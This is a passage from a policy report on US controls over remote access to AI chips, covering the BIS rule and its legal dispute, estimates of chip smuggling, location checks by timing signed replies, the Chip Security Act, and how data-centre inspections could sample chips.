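The duty could also affect the rest of a chain of resellers. If a chip supplier asks the operator in the five-country example who uses its machines, the operator can no longer safely give just the reseller's name. It has to get customer information from the reseller, which it previously had no legal reason to demand.

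Suppliers have the most influence over a data centre while it still wants to buy next year's chips, because it then has a strong reason to answer their questions. Once it has all the chips it needs, it can ignore those questions more easily.

A supplier that ships advanced chips without needing a licence must tell the recipient that supplying more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies would require one. The recipient is then responsible for obtaining it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The supplier must also tell the recipient that it must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. This warning makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance of the rule later.

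### Changes of use and existing customers

A data centre operator can come under the rule without buying more chips. Suppose the Japanese operator has 1,000 H200s at one site and rents 700 to its Shenzhen customer, which then asks for another 100. The 800 chips would give the customer about 12.7 million TPP. No chip moves, but BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence.

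The same could happen if a Chinese company buys one of the data centre's European customers mid-contract, because the customer's ultimate parent would change. An operator therefore cannot rely on the check it did when it opened the account.

The duty falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer, even if that party had no role in the original export. It also covers American-owned data centres abroad. In the five-country chain, the operator would normally make the change, but the finance company that owns the chips could not safely assume it had no responsibility if it knew about the change.

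Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The text requires them to "obtain" the licence by then, so applying on the last day would not be enough, and meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS decides.

BIS has said only that those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. An operator may therefore have to apply for a licence to continue a service it believes was lawful when it started. A separate provision gives suppliers up to 30 days to complete shipments already on their way.

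### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre can exceed 12 million TPP for a restricted company without a licence if the computing is only for a "commercial recommender system". This is software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the system that chooses the next video on a social media app. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS reasons that these systems are a smaller security threat than the models it wants to keep China from obtaining.

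The exception suits large Chinese shopping and video companies, which use a lot of computing power for recommendations. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. A company does not qualify if it runs recommendations during the day and trains a language model on the same chips at night, or if the system generates new content, such as descriptions of the products it recommends.

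It is difficult for a provider to check whether a customer is keeping to the exception. Recommender systems need both training and inference, so a monitor that only distinguishes between the two would not be enough. The provider could look for patterns typical of large language models, or set aside a cluster with software that the customer cannot change. Otherwise it has to rely on what the customer says.

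### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list.

BIS considers each application's effect on American security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. A buyer in Thailand could therefore find it harder to get chips because of the Thai government's record. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion.

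The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports should give BIS a useful record of where American companies are installing chips. BIS's home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, links to instructions for the reports and warns that they may change.

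This exemption covers only the licence requirement based on destination. An American cloud company can import 10,000 H200s into Malaysia for its own data centre without a licence, but it still needs one under § 744.24 to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. A Malaysian operator importing the same number of chips needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian.

Holland & Knight reports that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party is on a list of preapproved entities. BIS eased its export controls for the Emirates in July 2026. The exemption there depends on whether the companies are on the list, whereas an American headquarters is enough in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries.

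The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to assume that a customer's advanced design is not a restricted AI chip. They may need a licence to deliver the finished chips unless the designer is BIS-approved or qualifies as authorised. The change responds to cases like the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in some friendly countries, notably Israel, because they cannot qualify as authorised.

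### Why chips in the United States are outside the rule

A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H200s in Texas without triggering § 744.24. The section applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. The National Law Review points out that chips installed in Texas have not left the United States, so none of the three has happened. The customer's use of the chips does not change this unless BIS treats the computing service itself as an export, which it declined to do in 2009.

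Under this rule, the same customer renting the same chips needs a licence if the chips are in Japan but not if they are in Texas. One justification is that American officials can more easily get records from a provider in Texas, or order it to stop. Heim and Egan had made a similar argument for keeping Chinese customers with American providers that the government could monitor. But the United States still has no general rule requiring providers to identify foreign customers, because its 2024 proposal on IaaS never took effect. Sanctions and controls on helping foreign military intelligence still apply inside the country, but they cover far fewer customers.

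The gap could also lead restricted companies to move their work to American data centres. Whether this harms US security depends on the purpose of the control. If the main concern is secret military work, officials may prefer to have it done where they can investigate it. If they want to slow Chinese AI developers, the location of the chips makes little difference, because a model trained in Texas is as useful as one trained in Malaysia.

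### The dispute over legal authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), another rule from the same month, that the Act lets it regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of "items", and restrict items destined for uses that threaten national security. Renting out computing time is a service, so the dispute is over whether § 744.24 controls the service or what people do with chips.

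BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. A supplier already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in Malaysia. If that company could rent the same chips from another company there, it would get nearly all of the benefit that the licence requirement was meant to deny it. American export law has also long restricted items because of their end use, such as in missiles or nuclear weapons. A data centre serving a restricted customer can be described as another such use.

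WilmerHale says the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service provided by people outside the United States. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed the new law. BIS's earlier advice also weakens its case. But an agency can change its position, and supporting a clearer law does not prove that the old one was inadequate.

BIS's case is stronger when an American supplier ships 2,000 chips to a data centre that it knows will rent them to a Chinese developer. That is a physical export with a known use, and the Act plainly deals with exports. The case is weaker when a Japanese operator lets an existing customer use another 100 chips, because no goods are transferred in the ordinary sense. A court that accepted the rule for the first transaction might still find that BIS had exceeded its authority in the second.

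A court decision may be some time away. The 2018 Act let BIS issue the rule without first seeking public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual form of court review, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had acted wholly outside its powers or had violated the Constitution. Foreign operators also have to consider whether suing BIS is worth risking their future supply of chips.

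### BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule

Besides creating a new control, BIS said that the 2023 rule had already covered some remote access, because chips can be "for an entity" that never receives them. According to BIS, this includes chips that a restricted company bought through someone else, and chips in a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

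The old and new tests cover different arrangements. The examples below each assume one Chinese customer renting H200s.

| H200s in the data centre | Rented to the customer | Share of the total | TPP rented | Over 50% (2023 rule)? | Over 12 million TPP (§ 744.24)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.9 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No | No |
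| 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 79.2 million | No | Yes |

The 50% test could therefore affect a small data centre far below the new threshold if it does most of its work for one customer. A large cloud company might have rented out thousands of chips to Chinese customers without breaching the 2023 rule, because it had even more customers from elsewhere.

BIS's reading is plausible for a data centre built mainly to serve one Chinese company. The regulation used "for", which is broader than "to", and one could reasonably say that a cluster with only one user is for that user. The source of the 50% figure is less clear, since the 2023 text gave no percentage. BIS's own example was a Chinese cloud provider operating a data centre abroad, not one renting space on someone else's machines.

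BIS's conduct between 2023 and 2026 weakens the claim further. The 2009 and 2014 advice remained in place, and the May 2025 guidance warned about training for Chinese customers only in connection with weapons and military intelligence. In May 2026, BIS told genuine operators that they could keep using their chips. The National Law Review compares the new interpretation to discovering that a toaster you have just bought was on the counter all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable". These firms advise companies that the rule burdens, but their objection does not depend on siding with those companies, because exporters need to know what a rule means before they ship.

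A company that relied on the earlier advice may have good grounds to deny a violation, and reporting itself would amount to admitting one. But if it stays silent, BIS may find the transaction later. Many such companies will probably wait to see whether BIS brings a case based on this interpretation.

### Whether the threshold is too low

WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low. It is less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each customer. However, that allowance applied to shipments and did not cover countries under an arms embargo, while the new threshold applies to remote access by restricted companies.

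The threshold could apply to some ordinary businesses. Volvo Cars is headquartered in Sweden but controlled by Geely, which is headquartered in China. If Volvo rented 800 H200s in a Swedish data centre to develop driver assistance software, the data centre operator would appear to need an American licence. BIS could approve the application, but Volvo and the operator would have to wait, and Volvo might decide to buy computing power from a provider that uses fewer American chips.

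BIS's main defence is that it wants to control the running of powerful models as well as their training. Its explanation of the rule mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and someone could use an existing model to support any of these. A threshold high enough to affect only frontier training would not cover that use.

A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large project among providers. But § 744.24 has no mechanism for adding up rentals from unconnected providers, so a company could still rent 700 H200s from each of twenty providers and use all 14,000 to run models.

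### Reactions to the rule

The rule came out of a dispute within the US government. In its announcement, BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned following scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to ABC News. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

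Supporters in Congress want to go further. Senators have proposed giving Congress the power to review licences for advanced chips going to China, and having the United States press the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. These lawmakers see renting chips abroad as one of several loopholes, and believe closing it protects an American lead they consider important for security.

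Companies have mostly had to decide how to handle their existing contracts. Holland & Knight expects a large compliance burden at every stage, from chip designers to cloud companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists firms that finance data centres among those affected and advises them to review their customers immediately. Nvidia's 51% condition for data-centre operators closely matches BIS's 50% test, but not the new threshold.

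Malaysia's trade minister wants Washington to vet the buyers of American chips, but the rule places much of that work on suppliers and data centres. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed before the rule. That investigation does not depend on the rule because it concerns possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia.

BIS does not appear to have amended the rule by early December 2026. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster says industry should press it on the threshold and the method of combining linked sites. Data centre operators with Chinese customers cannot wait for the outcome, because their 90 days end less than a month after comments close.

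## Finding where the chips are

The American rule on remote access treats a chip in Texas differently from the same chip in Japan, so enforcing it depends on knowing where chips are. Officials may need to find large data centres, trace particular chips or work out where a computation is running. Satellites can find most of the biggest sites. A smuggled server is much harder to find, and a large training run may take place in several cities at once.

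### Large data centres

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI, which catalogues large AI data centres, finds the cooling units in satellite images, counts and measures the fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. Epoch AI then uses that figure to estimate the site's electrical capacity and the number of chips it could support. The result can be wrong by a factor of two, because similar-looking units run at different speeds and operators install spares.

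Local paperwork can narrow the range. An application for backup generators often lists how many there are and how much power each supplies, and a grid connection has a stated capacity. Images taken months apart show when each hall is finished. Power equipment can also expose a site whose building looks ordinary. xAI put its first Memphis cluster in a former appliance factory, but aerial photographs that an environmental group took in 2025 showed about 35 gas turbines outside.

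None of this shows whether the owner has installed the chips yet. It also doesn't show which chips are inside, because a hall of ordinary web-hosting servers needs similar fans.

The size of site that could escape notice can be roughly estimated from the earlier figure of 9,000 H100s for every 10 megawatts.

| Cluster | H100s | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the US remote-access rule | 758 | Under 1 MW | Very little; it fits in part of an ordinary building |
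| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 | 3.6 MW | Some extra cooling, easily mistaken for a factory's |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | 36 MW | Rows of cooling units and a large grid connection |
| A leading developer's site | 100,000 | 110 MW | A major construction project |

A site below about 10 megawatts could probably escape a satellite search if its owner used an existing factory or rented part of a larger data centre. Above about 50 megawatts, hiding it would be difficult. These limits are guesses based on the size of the equipment. As newer chips do more work per megawatt, a site small enough to hide will hold more computing power. The host country's government can find smaller sites than a foreign government can, because it can ask the electricity company for a list of large customers.

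Satellites are much more useful for overseeing frontier training than for enforcing the American rule, because installations at the rule's threshold are far too small to see from above.

### Estimates of chip smuggling

Nobody can directly count successfully smuggled chips. *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) reports an estimate that about 140,000 advanced AI chips entered China illegally in 2024. On that estimate, smuggled chips provided about 6% of China's inference capacity and 10% of its training capacity. Higher estimates put these shares at 30% and 40%.

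The figure of 140,000 matches the median estimate in a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Their estimates ranged from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because researchers have to work from press reports, court documents and traders' claims, which may describe one shipment twice or miss others.

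Known cases can provide a rough minimum for the number of smuggled chips. Senator Mike Rounds's office said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If a chip costs about $35,000, including its share of the server, one such deal by each network would total about 23,000 chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. If prosecutors are right, that scheme alone could have involved more than 50,000 chips.

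Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. It told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But that statement covers only the diversion that has been found, and the estimates are meant to include undetected diversion as well. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in a low estimate.

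Two recent discoveries involve Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow the company to sell to China. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that B300s had been found in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. Later that month the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Gigabyte could tell from its records where the servers first went, but not where anyone took them afterwards.

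### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's location could be checked by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. Satellite navigation is less suitable, because its signals are easy to fake and often do not reach inside data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a timing check would use the secret cryptographic key already in each advanced AI chip.

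1. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.

2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and a different chip cannot produce the signature.

3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

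Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. It could be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

Suppose an operator says that its chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of the server, so it cannot be in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply through fibre from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

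The check is less useful near a border. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China. The regulator would need a server close enough to the data centre to get a faster reply, or several servers in different places. Each reply time limits the chip's location to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists combining these distances as a technical challenge, because the delay on each route depends on more than distance.

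### How accurate the tests are

Published evidence for AI chips is still limited. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that timed ordinary network requests from a rented cloud GPU to computers at known locations. The researchers then rejected any claimed location outside the area where the distance circles around those computers overlapped.

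Of the 169 probes that responded, one replied in less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location, so that location was probably wrong. The researchers looked for the position that agreed with the most measurements and discarded the outlier. They call the result a location "alibi" because it can disprove a false claim without finding the exact building.

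Work on ordinary computers gives some idea of the precision. In 2006 Gueye and colleagues used the same overlapping circles and reported median errors below 25 km in western Europe and below 100 km in the United States. Both regions have dense networks and many possible landmarks, so errors elsewhere may be larger. Even an error of a few hundred kilometres would distinguish southern Malaysia from China, though it would not show which data centre in Johor had the chip.

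*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as relatively imprecise and estimates that its introduction is two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could start using it in about a year. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The higher figure is about the price of 350 advanced chips.

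### What a smuggler could do about it

An owner can always make a chip look further away by slowing its reply, which widens the circle of possible locations and makes the check inconclusive. Making it look closer is harder. Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that smugglers can easily route location signals through proxy networks. This is a good objection to software that infers a chip's location from its internet address, but it is much weaker against a timed and signed reply, because a detour makes the reply slower.

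Faster connections are a more serious problem. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre could make a chip seem closer than it is. This works if the regulator calculates distance from normal internet delays, because private fibre can be faster. Using the speed of light in fibre instead would prevent most of this error, but radio signals travel faster still, at about 300 km per millisecond. To allow for radio links, the regulator would have to assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away.

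A smuggler could also attack the trusted parts of the system by extracting the key from a chip or taking control of a landmark server. A computer in Malaysia could then use the stolen key to answer in the chip's place while the chip worked in China.

But a smuggler may not need any of these methods, because a chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It works best for honest owners who want to prove that their chips are where they should be. To learn anything from a missing response, the regulator needs a list of the chips that should respond, and someone has to investigate the ones that don't.

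Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS investigate by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips and BIS asked for 20, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the missing chips was among them. BIS could lend replacements, and data centres already swap out faulty chips, so the disruption should be small. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a false serial number.

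### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Customers could choose whether to install it. The software, Fleet Intelligence, also helps them monitor how well their chips are working. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service. On Blackwell and newer chips, Fleet Intelligence can also cryptographically confirm that the hardware is genuine.

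On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records are used in BIS audits and that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Based on the earlier estimates of the world's stock, that is probably no more than a couple of per cent of Nvidia's AI chips.

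The new requirement should increase that share, but Nvidia has not said when it starts or how auditors will verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid. The requirement covers only cloud companies, so a trading firm that buys servers and resells them would not have to install anything unless Nvidia or its distributors added a separate condition to the sale.

Reports differ on who receives the data. TecnoAndroid says the readings go to a cloud service run by Nvidia. But TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. If the customer decides what an auditor sees, the software can help confirm an honest customer's inventory but is unlikely to reveal when a dishonest one moves its chips.

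The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, was due to face questions in Congress. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to both Huang and the board. John Busenbark, a management professor, told Reuters that the job was probably "more ceremonial than substantive". The same doubt applies to the location checks, because Nvidia would be policing its own paying customers.

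### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill would require the Commerce Department to make sure that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion.

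Despite the name, the mechanism need not be inside the chip. The options in House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

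The committee's March 2026 version of the bill still let Commerce choose among such methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. The bill allows such tags but doesn't require them, because Commerce could accept a yearly inventory instead.

The bill would also make chip makers report credible information about diversion. Its wording covers chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

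Supporters have added the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Both houses must still pass the final defence bill, and the president must sign it. The administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

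The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, companies could export chips without a mechanism until late 2027. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises this delay and objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which a dishonest owner could prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits is sensible. Commerce could address it by requiring visits at short notice, which the bill's wording does not rule out.

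Until the bill becomes law, BIS has no general rule that exported chips must report their location. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS's licence and shipping records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many it still has. Inventories under the former Validated End-User scheme could have shown the difference.

### Objections from chip makers and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and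 Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, though it is less certain that tracking would work against a determined smuggler.

Cost is a weaker objection to timed signals than to regular site visits. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signals were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae.

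A broader worry is that customers will stop buying American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States already restricts its own companies in that market, so Huawei's sales there are poor evidence that a buyer in Malaysia or France would reject a chip because it had to answer a signal used to check its location.

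Buyers may worry more about what else the software can do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden functions for tracking them or shutting them down. Nvidia denied it. Parameter reports that Beijing also cautioned Nvidia about such features when the company introduced the location software. Nvidia says the software only reads information and has no "kill switch", according to Wccftech.

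China's suspicion is partly self-interested, since tracking would make smuggling chips into China harder, but other governments have similar reasons for concern. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information on location and computing capacity can reveal other strategic secrets. A record of where every advanced chip operates might help a foreign intelligence service choose targets, so an allied government could reasonably ask who keeps the record and for how long.

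The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Foster wants to go further, and says he will propose a law in 2027 requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would verify the licence before connecting. This would resemble a premises licence enforced by the hardware. Chips that cannot work without permission would justify some of the fears about kill switches, and they would have to resist tampering by their owners. The board found no consensus on whether hardware can do this well enough for use between governments. Experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

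### Computations with no single address

A GPU in Singapore would send a landmark server the same reply whether it was serving an American company or, in Hoefer's example, an intermediary with ties to China. A customer's work may also move between chips.

A cloud customer usually chooses a region, and the provider's scheduling software assigns the work to suitable servers that are free. If a server fails, the software restarts the job on another one from a saved copy. A finished model may run in a dozen regions at once, and two questions from the same person may go to different countries if one site is busy. The provider can normally use its logs to reconstruct where the work ran, as a list of servers and times.

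A frontier training run can also be spread across several sites. Google said in 2025 that, as with Gemini Ultra, it had trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, using groups of 8,960 TPUs. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was connecting new sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,000 km apart, so that they could work on the same training job.

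When a training run is split between distant sites, the amount of data they exchange matters more than the distance between them. A signal between Atlanta and Wisconsin takes at least 5 milliseconds each way, while one step of a large training run can take many seconds. But if a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes, one site has to send two terabytes to the other at every step. This takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, which would leave the chips idle most of the time. At 10 terabits per second it takes 1.6 seconds, so companies that can afford that much fibre can train across distant sites in nearly the usual way.

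Developers without such connections exchange data less often, as in the INTELLECT-1 run described earlier. In March 2026, a group released Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about one two-hundredth of 10^26. Training runs over the ordinary internet are growing quickly but are still much smaller than frontier runs.

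Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because machines can generate a model's practice answers separately and send back only the results. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, generated practice answers on contributors' computers in different places for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in May 2025. The sites that generate answers still need updated copies of the model, but they do not have to exchange data after every step.

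Splitting a training run across sites can also make it harder to see from above. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 36 megawatts, and a single site that size would be hard to miss. Five sites with 6,500 H100s each would use about 7 megawatts apiece and could pass for ordinary industrial buildings. The fast fibre between them would be a better clue, since someone has to lease or build it. American law already counts some linked data centres together, but BIS would first have to learn that the link existed.

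A regulator could ask the developer for a list of every site used in a run, then compare it with the providers' scheduling logs and with signed replies from a sample of the chips. This would work best inside one company, where a single scheduler records all the work. If the sites belonged to four providers in four countries, each government could demand only the part of the list covering its own territory. A licence for one building would cover only work done there, so a licence for the whole run would have to name the developer and include any site it added later.

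## Inspection and penalties

Satellite images and signed replies can show a regulator roughly where chips are. To find out what a data centre contains and whom it serves, the regulator also has to send inspectors who can examine the operator's records. Operators have more reason to keep honest records if they expect them to be checked and a false entry could bring a heavy penalty.

### What an inspector could establish

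Before a visit, the operator would supply a list of its chips, with each chip's serial number and position. The inspector would choose some at random and inspect them in person. Labels are easy to fake, so the inspector would have each selected chip sign a random number with its built-in key, as in the location check described earlier. The inspector would also pick a few racks on the floor and check them against the list, which could reveal undeclared chips.

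The inspector could then compare power and network use with the declared activity. Suppose an operator says it uses 20,000 H100s to run a chatbot. The chips would need about 22 megawatts when busy. If the meter showed a steady 22 megawatts day and night for ten weeks, and little data left the building, the chips were more likely training a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between machines. These devices could keep taking readings between visits.

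The inspector can also compare the operator's bills with the chip-hours available. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips offer 14.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator billed customers for 10 million, and its logs show 1 million hours of repairs and idle time. The other 3.4 million hours are equivalent to about 4,700 chips running all month for someone who is not in the accounts. The inspector would also sample the bills and check that each has a customer file, with identity documents that match the company that pays and the people who log in.

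### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to check every chip. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, a chip picked at random from the list has a 95% chance of being there. For a sample of n chips:

chance of finding no gap = (1 − share missing)^n

If 5% of a site's chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 59 includes none of them is 0.95^59, or 0.0485, so the inspector has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same sample size works for a site with 5,000 chips or 500,000, because the result depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the total. Detecting a smaller missing share with the same confidence requires a larger sample.

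| Share missing | Chips missing from a site of 20,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 |
| 3.8% | 758 (the capacity threshold of the US remote-access rule) | 78 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |

A site that had lost 1% of its chips would pass a check of 59 chips more than half the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against small thefts.

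The sample also has to be spread across many servers. H100s usually come eight to a server, and a smuggler would probably take whole servers. Checking all 64 chips in eight servers would therefore amount to only eight independent checks, with a 34% chance of finding a 5% loss. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers takes more walking but brings the chance back to 95%.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

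The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake one. The American case over $2.5 billion of AI servers suggests that a visual check can fail badly. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought the servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

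When the manufacturer audited the company in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Sun's plea does not settle the charges against the other two defendants. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, is not a defendant.

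An inspector can detect a replica with a copied label by asking it to sign a random number, which it cannot do. The inspector would have to insist on connecting the sampled servers to power for this test, even in a warehouse, where an owner can plausibly say that they are waiting for installation. One successful test is not enough, because in other cases people removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Tamper-evident seals and return visits at short notice would make removing them riskier.

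### Chips in place, users elsewhere

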